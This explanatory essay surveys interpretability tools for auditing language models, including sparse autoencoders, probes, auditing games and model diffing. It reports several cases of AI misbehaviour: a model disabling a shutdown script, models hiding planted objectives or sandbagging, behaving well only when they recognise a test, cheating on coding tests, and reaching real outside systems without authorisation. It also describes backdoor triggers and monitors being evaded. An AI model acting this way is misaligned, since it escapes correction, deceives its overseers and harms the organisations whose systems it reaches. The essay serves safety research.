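The harmful-intent study contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to put less effort into SAE research. Smith and colleagues were concerned mainly that, after so much investment, clear cases of SAEs beating simpler methods were so hard to find. They thought no single negative result would have justified the decision.

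In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach, pragmatic interpretability. It recommends that researchers pick a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' balance of sparsity and reconstruction error, because nobody knew what a given error meant for any practical use. Models had also become more interesting to study because they now showed behaviours such as recognising tests, but most interpretability methods struggled with long reasoning and multi-step tasks.

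The team's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they did not need a full account of the model to find it.

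Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behavior is to read its written reasoning and test a change to the prompt, without examining its internals. Google DeepMind's team did this to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

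A commenter on the post objected to the new approach, arguing that major scientific advances, such as Newton's and Darwin's, rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of it to continue. They are judging where the next researcher would do the most good when time is short, and the probing results support that judgement only for questions that someone has already formulated.

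### What a probe needs from the auditor

A probe needs labelled examples, and auditors may have very few for the most worrying behaviours. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples. One task was to detect spam. The other was to detect when Llama 3.3 70B contradicted the answer it gave under neutral questioning, for instance because the prompt pressured it to agree with a boss.

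Ordinary (negative) examples are easy to collect, so the researchers compared training on a balanced set with training on all the negatives they had, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. Adding positive examples written by a language model also helped with spam, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using generated examples to expand the positive set tenfold or more made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to detect the language model's style.

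Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success in detecting spam, a simple concept, doesn't guarantee success on a new and complex kind of misbehaviour. The dishonesty task is closer to an auditor's concerns, but it covers models that are dishonest under pressure from the prompt. A model that deceives people without such pressure might have different activations, and an auditor is unlikely to have confirmed examples of such deception to train on.

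The training examples also determine what the probe measures. The probe trained on passages about either rivers or loans uses the direction (0, 1). On the passage about both, which has activations (5, −1), it scores −1 and misses the rivers, although they are present at strength 2. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, AI-written passages were more likely to end in a full stop, and both an SAE latent and an ordinary probe responded to the punctuation. The researchers found the problem by reading the latent's description, then confirmed that they could also have found it by checking which tokens in other text most activated the probe. Auditors should run that check whichever tool they use.

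Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a probe catches 90% of the deceptive conversations but also flags 1% of the honest ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. A flag alone is therefore weak evidence of deception, but the probe is still useful if a person or a slower method can check the flagged conversations.

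A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A probe for political flattery will not reveal that a pharmacy's AI assistant favours one brand of headache tablet, even if the same activations contain information about both.

An auditor with a specific concern should therefore start with a probe and spend most of the effort on the examples used to train and test it. Both classes should include the obvious correlates, and the test set should come from different sources than the training set and include other languages where relevant. SAEs are most useful here for finding faults in the data and for explaining a decision to someone it affects. At this depth of auditing, polysemantic neurons are a smaller obstacle than the shortage of real examples of the behaviour the auditor fears.

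## Do these tools uncover behaviour the auditor does not know about?

Auditors have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and other white-box tools to find planted behaviours that nobody had described to them. However, in a benchmark of 56 models, an AI auditor did best with tools that only send prompts, and SAEs helped it very little. There is even less evidence that reading a model's internals helps auditors find behaviours that nobody planted.

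### How an auditing game works

Open-ended discovery is hard to measure on an ordinary model because nobody has a full list of what there is to find. An auditing game creates a known answer. One group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who haven't been told what it is try to identify it. Tools are scored by their uplift, which is how much more often investigators succeed with a tool than without it.

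Marks and colleagues ran such a game with four human teams in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward-model sycophancy, giving whatever answers it expects its scoring system to rate highly, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that builds on this work. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by inspecting which latents were active.

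The game showed that people can find a concealed objective without knowing in advance what it is, but four teams are too few to show how much the SAE contributed. Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need no access to the model's internals, such as making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal things the model conceals when it writes as the assistant. Access to training data can make such techniques unnecessary, as it did in the automated audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

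Prompting a model isn't always enough, though. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was insufficient to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities).

### AuditBench

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which let them run more than 11,000 audits.

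Researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invented citations about AI safety, and a third became more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it.

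Many of these models revealed their planted behaviour when asked. The researchers collected the prompts that led to this, rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the new versions. For half of the models they used KTO, a training method that also penalises the original replies, and this made the models less likely to reveal the behaviour. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training models to hide it gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

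The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten predictions of the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because an auditor might have to investigate nine wrong predictions to find the right one. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the scores don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model.

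The black-box tools included user sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message, and text completion, in which it continues raw text outside any conversation. A third tool, prefilling, supplies the first few words of the target's reply. In the assisted versions of these tools, another AI model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran them and returned the results to the investigator.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
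|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Unassisted versions of the three tools above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and a form of steering based on prefilled confessions. Each did better than chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, but neither matched the assisted black-box tools overall.

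White-box tools helped most where the audit was already easiest. On models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After KTO training, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than without them.

The hardest targets were trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these targets, no black-box or white-box tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points, so the advantage of the assisted tools also depended largely on the training documents. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw is likely to produce something similar when an auditor asks it to continue a text. A model whose flaw arose by accident would not usually have been trained on such documents.

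The SAE's clearest success involved a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this bias in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until it found the bias. Researchers hope open-ended discovery will work this way, with an unexpected latent suggesting a question that the auditor would not otherwise have asked. But the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools.

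No white-box tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The SAE tool recorded latents on 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts involved an Anthropic researcher, the relevant latents may never have been active. With assisted user sampling, which has the model write users' messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated such users.

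### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues had developed each tool using a quicker test of whether its output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test failed to help the investigator, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE found a directly relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and usually did not test for this kind of cheating. A purer latent would probably not have fixed this. The label was already clear, but it described only the type of problem on which the model cheated, and the same latent would be active on the same prompts in many models that do not cheat.

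The investigator also made poor use of evidence that did not come from latents. In two thirds of the runs that offered the unassisted text-completion tool, the investigator never used it. Petri's summaries explicitly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time looking into those.

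Polysemantic latents may have caused some of the noise. The SAE tool listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and the researchers found that at many tokens these had no common theme. They had another language model discard such tokens before the investigator saw the list. An unusual but genuine combination of latents might also look incoherent, so such a filter could remove evidence of the unexpected behaviour an auditor is looking for. Even so, most of the failures the researchers describe come from the investigator's choice of what to test. They expect the gap to narrow as AI investigators become more capable.

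### Comparing a model with an earlier version

The search becomes much easier if the auditor has a copy of the model from before the training that caused the problem. The auditor can then look for what changed between the two versions, rather than for anything strange about one model. This approach is called model diffing.

Using SAEs to compare a model before and after finetuning needs some care, because two SAEs can differ just because of their random seeds. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which they present as preliminary work. They start with an SAE trained on the original model and finetune it as well as the model. Each latent then has a counterpart in the original SAE, so the researchers can see how it has changed.

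OpenAI researchers used model diffing to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. According to *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), they began by selecting the latents whose activations changed most after the problematic finetuning. These latents were candidates for further tests, because finetuning also changes a model's style and subject matter, and a large change in activation does not show that a latent causes the misbehaviour.

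Neurons are easier to match between versions, because finetuning adjusts a neuron's weights but leaves it the same unit. Shone and Dunlap compared base and finetuned models neuron by neuron in the second part of their study. They used models with three kinds of planted behaviour: backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off; emergent misalignment; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs although the text doesn't seem to express it. They found neurons behind these behaviours and used the comparison to build auditing methods that detect such behaviours from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

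Finetuning has been found to reuse functions that neurons already had. This helps an auditor who has both the base and finetuned models, because descriptions of the base model's neurons should remain useful after finetuning. But an auditor who has only the finetuned model might see nothing unusual, because the neurons that produce the hidden behaviour have ordinary descriptions.

A Claude agent or a similarity search also chose neurons to serve as detectors, without any labelled examples. The choice was based on the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, its automatic description and the words the J-lens shows it makes more likely. These detectors generally found harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. An auditor who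 suspects something new could therefore build a rough detector straight away and train a probe after collecting enough examples.

The same methods exposed a problem with "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn dangerous cybersecurity facts. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and those that generalised seemed to work much like a backdoor. An auditor who only asked such a model questions could conclude that the knowledge was gone. This result is useful for neuron-level auditing because the researchers did not make these models to test auditors, though an auditor still has to know which knowledge to look for.

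### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Auditing games are useful only if success on planted behaviours predicts success on natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy to audit, because narrow finetuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A fault that develops throughout training could be spread more widely across them.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They gave small language models, with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. For each quirk, they trained seven versions of the model in different ways. Because a quirk that appears more often is easier to find with any tool, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the versions showed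 the quirk about equally often when a prompt called for it.

Most of the versions were finished models that received extra training on the quirk. For a more realistic version, the researchers went back to a late stage of the model's original training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. They changed some pairs so that the better answer reflected the quirk, then repeated the stage. Activation oracles and steering generally had their lowest or second-lowest scores on models trained this way.

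The difference was larger when the researchers trained a model of another type to imitate the answers of a model with a quirk. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the models that learned it directly and 16.3% of the time in the imitators, although both groups of models showed the quirk at similar rates. This may be because training data written to plant a quirk has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model. An imitator learns only from another model's normal-sounding answers, so it may not acquire those traces.

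Diluting the quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and changed it little in the other four. Reordering the same data also made little difference. Changing the source of the submarine data had a larger effect, even though the quirk and its frequency stayed the same.

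These results suggest that games based on narrow finetuning overstate how well white-box tools would work on a fault that arose in ordinary training. They are less informative about SAEs, which produced so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The models were also very small, and a preference for Italian food may leave different traces in a model than an intention to deceive would.

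Games can also make an audit unrealistically hard. AuditBench's models were trained to resist questioning, while a fault that arises naturally might be obvious to anyone who read enough of the model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues deliberately searched for quirks using unrelated prompts, on which the models almost never showed them. An auditor of a real chatbot could look at conversations on every subject.

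The best results in the study generally depended on comparing the model with an earlier version. A developer has many earlier versions of its own model, but often no natural one to compare it with. If an assistant learned to favour a brand of headache tablet from the web pages in its first stage of training, every later version would have the same habit, and comparing those versions would not reveal it.

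### Behaviours that nobody planted

A different approach is to start with things that models already do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that finds unexpected behaviours and tests what causes them:

1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. An AI investigator reads the answers and picks out something unexpected.
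3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the mistake.

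The researchers used such experiments to test interpretability tools. A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by 15 points or less. The investigator had thought the "no" edits worth trying, so these cases were not easy.

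Opus could make up to five requests to a tool that reads activations. An SAE request returned the descriptions of the 15 most active latents at each of up to 32 tokens. The other tools were activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. None of the three tools improved on predictions made from the conversation alone, for Gemma or for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

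Karvonen and colleagues suggest that similar tools do better in auditing games because narrow finetuning often leaves a concept active where it doesn't belong. For example, if a model has been finetuned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Strategies like this also work on the model from Marks and colleagues' game.

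In the Gemma example, the active latents wouldn't look unusual, because latents for minimums, maximums and number ranges should be active in any explanation of that function. The auditor needs to know that the names caused the mistake, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. The tools usually described the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Natural language autoencoders stated the link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

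Perfectly monosemantic latents would have the same limitation, because they would still provide only a list of concepts, with no indication of which led to which. Finding those links might require tracing connections through the weights, which is the aim of attribution graphs, but the study did not test such methods. It also excluded steering and other changes to the activations, because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict.

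The test also differs from open-ended discovery because Opus already knew the behaviour and a possible cause, so it only had to judge a hypothesis. Defenders of interpretability tools often say that the tools' strength is in suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this too, because in the published cases they looked at where natural language autoencoders had suggested a cause, Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. That is a serious criticism, although a correct guess on a list is less useful than a lead that comes with some evidence from the model itself.

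CHIVE is a method of open-ended discovery that doesn't use the model's internals. It produced thousands of explanations for about $1 to $2 each. It found, for example, a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to another programming language. CHIVE seems a better starting point than a list of latents for finding faults that appear in ordinary answers. But it can find only what the model does on the prompts in its collection, so it would almost certainly miss a behaviour that depends on a secret phrase.

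### Pre-deployment assessments and real incidents

Developers use white-box tools when they assess new models. Anthropic publishes its assessments in reports called system cards. Karvonen and colleagues describe how, in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to study questions that no other method can settle. These include whether the model suspects a test without saying so, whether it is thinking about how its answer will be graded, and whether it has negative emotions that it does not express. Because nobody knows the true answers, Anthropic presents most of these findings with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

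People had already thought to ask all three questions. The researchers who suppressed Sonnet 4.5's test awareness also knew in advance what they were looking for.

In 2026 Anthropic also investigated four real cases of misconduct, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching records of what the models had done (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

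The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident when they scanned that set in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

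Reading activations might have been of little use at that stage, since the evidence was already in the transcripts and the main difficulty was how many there were. It could matter more for the next question, whether Claude believed it was in a simulation when it attacked those systems. A model that was mistaken about its situation needs different treatment from one that knew the systems were real and attacked them anyway. Lindsey gives these investigations as examples of work that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently invested heavily in.

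Outside testing revealed a fifth incident. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In August the institute published its report, and in October Anthropic published its own analysis of why the model had acted this way.

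After these incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about what the company's models had done in cybersecurity evaluations.

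## Can an audit of internals show that a behaviour is absent?

An audit of a large model's internals cannot yet show that a behaviour is absent. One convincing example is enough to prove that a hidden behaviour exists, but proving that there is none requires a tool that covers every part of the model that could produce the behaviour, and a result that holds on every input that could trigger it. Sharkey and colleagues use a similar standard when they define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs".

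Audits can support a weaker claim, which is that a behaviour is rare under stated conditions.

### What 10,000 clean prompts can show

Suppose the education ministry's auditor draws 10,000 prompts independently and at random from pupils' real use of the homework helper. The auditor runs a detector on the model's activations for each prompt and finds no case in which the safeguards switch off. If this happens on a share p of prompts and the detector never misses it, the probability of finding no cases is

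(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This probability is 5% when the rate p is about 0.03%, and lower when p is higher. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 0.03%. For n prompts, the bound is about 3/n.

If the detector catches only half of true cases, the bound doubles to 0.06%. In general, the bound is about 3/(sn), where s is the share of true cases that the detector catches and n is the number of clean prompts. On a service that handles a million prompts a day, a bound of 0.06% still allows up to 600 cases a day. To lower the bound to one in a million with the same detector, the auditor would need six million clean prompts.

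The auditor also has to know s, which is difficult without confirmed cases to test the detector on. An average across behaviours can mislead. Suppose an SAE has a usable latent for half of all behaviours and none for the rest. It detects about half of the cases overall, but either nearly all or none of the cases of any single behaviour. If it detects none, the 10,000 prompts would have looked clean whether or not the model had the behaviour, and checking more prompts would not help.

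A secret trigger causes a different problem. If no pupil ever types the phrase that switches off the safeguards, the behaviour's rate in real use is zero. The bound is then correct, but it doesn't cover what happens when somebody who knows the phrase uses it. Testers can't realistically find the phrase by guessing, because five words chosen from a list of 10,000 can form 10²⁰ phrases, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

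Reading a model's internals could in principle do better than testing, because the weights that recognise a backdoor's trigger phrase are there even when nobody types it. Shone and Dunlap found neurons behind planted backdoors by comparing finetuned models with their base versions. Without an earlier version to compare, an auditor would need something closer to a complete inventory of the model. Most tools build their inventories from activations, and a unit that responds only to the trigger phrase would be inactive on all 10,000 prompts in a test that didn't include it.

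### What dictionaries leave out

According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in activations. Some newer SAEs score much higher, but an SAE with a high score can still have large gaps.

Language models produce extremely large activations at a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, and these can put most of the variation in a layer along a single direction (Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). If that direction has 99.9% of the variation, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reproduces it perfectly and misses a third of everything else will miss only 0.03% in total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, the SAEs missed 12–33% of the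 variation outside that direction.

These SAEs were fairly small, with four times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. In the much larger Gemma Scope 2 release, the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the overall error. Delisle and Tan also tried removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by a third for Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

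An auditor can't assume that the missing 12% of the variation is unimportant, because a small share of the variation can have a large effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers working on the J-lens split the vector for a concept into two parts, one made up of a few J-lens word directions and the other containing the rest. The first part typically had only 6–7% of the variation. When the researchers swapped it for the matching part of another concept, that other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did this in only 5%.

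The gaps in what SAEs capture are also partly systematic. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict SAEs' errors from the original activations with a linear formula. Depending on the SAE, the formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, which suggests that the SAEs were failing to learn whole regions of activation space. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so an auditor who uses a larger SAE to check a smaller one's results may miss the same things both times.

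In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as SAEs became wider. A stronger encoder barely reduced it. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the total unexplained share as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

This gives 31% for an SAE with 16,000 latents, 22% for one with a million and 19% for one with a billion. The constant of 18.6% is an extrapolation from SAEs of limited size, and other methods might avoid it. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* also found that a constant error term improved the fit to its data, and suggested unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason. An auditor could ignore such noise if it didn't affect the model's predictions, but Engels and colleagues found that both the predictable and the unpredictable parts of the error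 did, roughly in proportion to their size.

### Measuring the loss in training compute

Researchers often report how much an SAE's reconstruction harms a model's predictions as "loss recovered", which compares using the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when a layer's activations are set to zero, and is 2.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The SAE recovers (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2) = 95% of the loss. Even with 95% recovered, the remaining increase of 0.5 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by about 40%.

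*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a more demanding measure, based on how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted. With an SAE of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual scale.

This was the best result Bushnaq knew of (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*). Bushnaq guesses that most SAEs preserve the equivalent of 1–10% of the original compute, or less. Those figures are for an SAE at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

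A loss of 90% of the compute means that the reconstructed model is much weaker, though it can still write fluent text. It does not mean that the SAE misses 90% of the features. An auditor may be most concerned about the abilities that disappear, because they distinguish a new model from its predecessors.

### Missing features

Rare concepts are the most likely to have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE trained on its activations, with 34 million latents of which about 12 million were in use, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. As a rough rule, an SAE needs about a billion latents in use before it has one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that mapping every concept in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

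A secret phrase that never appears in the SAE's training data would not get a latent even in a wider dictionary. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that an unlucky random seed could also make an SAE miss a feature crucial to safety.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But an auditor searching the dictionary would find no entry for that city, and would have to guess which latents to combine.

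Common features can be missing too. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of SAEs for a model trained on chess games, where researchers knew which properties of the board to look for. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for how well single latents identified these properties. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the model's activations contained the information.

### Features that are not single directions

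A list of directions can also mislead an auditor because some features are not single directions. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular features in Mistral and Llama models, and "onion-like" ones in small recurrent networks. Shi and colleagues mention a language model that represents a character count along a curve. An SAE can approximate a curve with many latents that each cover a short stretch. The auditor then sees separate entries and may not realise that they represent values of a single variable.

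Bushnaq argues that a model's features might not fit into one dictionary even if every feature is a direction. In Bushnaq's example, a model represents 1,000 animals in a space with 50 dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is a particular combination of these attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses.

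Every animal activation can then be written as a sum of animal directions or as a sum of attribute directions, but adding both sums would count everything twice. If the auditor uses a dictionary of animals, a circuit that reads size appears as a thousand weak connections. If the auditor uses a dictionary of attributes, the circuits for facts about animals are equally hard to follow. One commenter objected that the attributes are the true units and the animals are only combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that an auditor who used only attributes would still struggle to recognise the circuits that read the animal directions.

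The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often real models work this way. If some do, a dictionary could reproduce every activation perfectly and still leave out variables the model uses.

### How much do attribution graphs explain?

Attribution graphs also leave things out. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the graphs capture. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels through latents without passing through an error term. The completeness score is more lenient because it counts individual connections instead of whole paths, so a path that includes an error term can still get partial credit.

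In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues applied both scores to a larger open model. Their cross-layer transcoder shares a fixed number of active latents among the layers, so harder layers can have more.

| Source | Model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
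| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The models and transcoders differ too much for a ranking, but in two of the three cases nearly two fifths of the influence passed through unexplained errors. In Zhuo and colleagues' main comparison of designs, their method left 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained on average, and around 40% in the hardest middle layers.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the graph. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found the graphs satisfying, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues also warn against combining such figures, because shares of variation, of influence and of prompts measure different things. None of these shares measures how much of a model anyone understands, which Hilton put at less than 0.01% for top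 models.

Using neurons as the units of analysis avoids the error terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph containing every MLP neuron has a replacement score of 1, since it replaces nothing. With only 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the same number of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. An auditor who switches to neurons can therefore give an account without gaps, but it will be much longer.

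### What would remain if every unit were clean?

Polysemanticity causes most of the reconstruction problem, because auditors need a second network mainly to separate mixed units. If researchers solved this completely, every unit would have one known meaning, and the units together would reproduce the model exactly. The ministry could then find the units that control the safeguards and trace the connections backwards to see what might switch them off.

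Even if every unit had a clean label, an audit would still have to show that no possible input could activate the set of units that produces the behaviour. A unit's label describes what activated it in the text that researchers examined, so clean labels can't establish whether some untried sequence of words could activate that set.

Harmful behaviour can also come from a combination of harmless units. The pharmacy's assistant might have one unit for headaches, one for requests for advice and one for a brand of tablet. All three belong in such a model, and the fault is a connection that favours the brand when the first two are active. A model with a million units has about 500 billion pairs to check and more than 10¹⁷ groups of three.

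It is uncertain how much models rely on such combinations within a layer. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a second network to predict an SAE's errors from its latents, including pairs of latents that were active together. This reduced the error by 23% at one layer of a three-billion-parameter model. But about 95% of the correction came from simple sums of latents, which a larger SAE might have learned anyway, so the result is only weak evidence that interactions explain what SAEs miss. It also doesn't cover interactions between layers, where a model does most of its computing.

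The number of units would be a problem even if they didn't interact. If describing and testing each unit cost one dollar, 16 million units would cost $16 million, which a large developer could afford, but a trillion units would cost $1 trillion. Even if 99.9% of the labels were correct, a model with a million units would have 1,000 wrong labels, and a claim that a behaviour is absent could depend on any of them.

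Finally, a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did in Anthropic's audit. Clean units would make this awareness easier to find and suppress, but the auditor would still have to show that the model then behaved as it would in real use. Prompts from real conversations help, although a model might notice that the files or tools in a replayed task are not real. People or models with something to hide can also defeat monitors that read internal activity.

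### One layer of evidence or near-complete understanding?

Researchers disagree about how far these limits can be overcome. Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that auditors should treat interpretability as one imperfect layer of evidence among several. They would combine it with behavioural tests, searches of the training data and monitoring after release, and wouldn't expect any single method to prove safety.

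How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses different faults from the first. If two checks each miss 20% of faults independently, both will miss only 4%, but if they miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Engels and colleagues found that SAEs share blind spots, which is a reason to pair an SAE with a different kind of evidence instead of another SAE.

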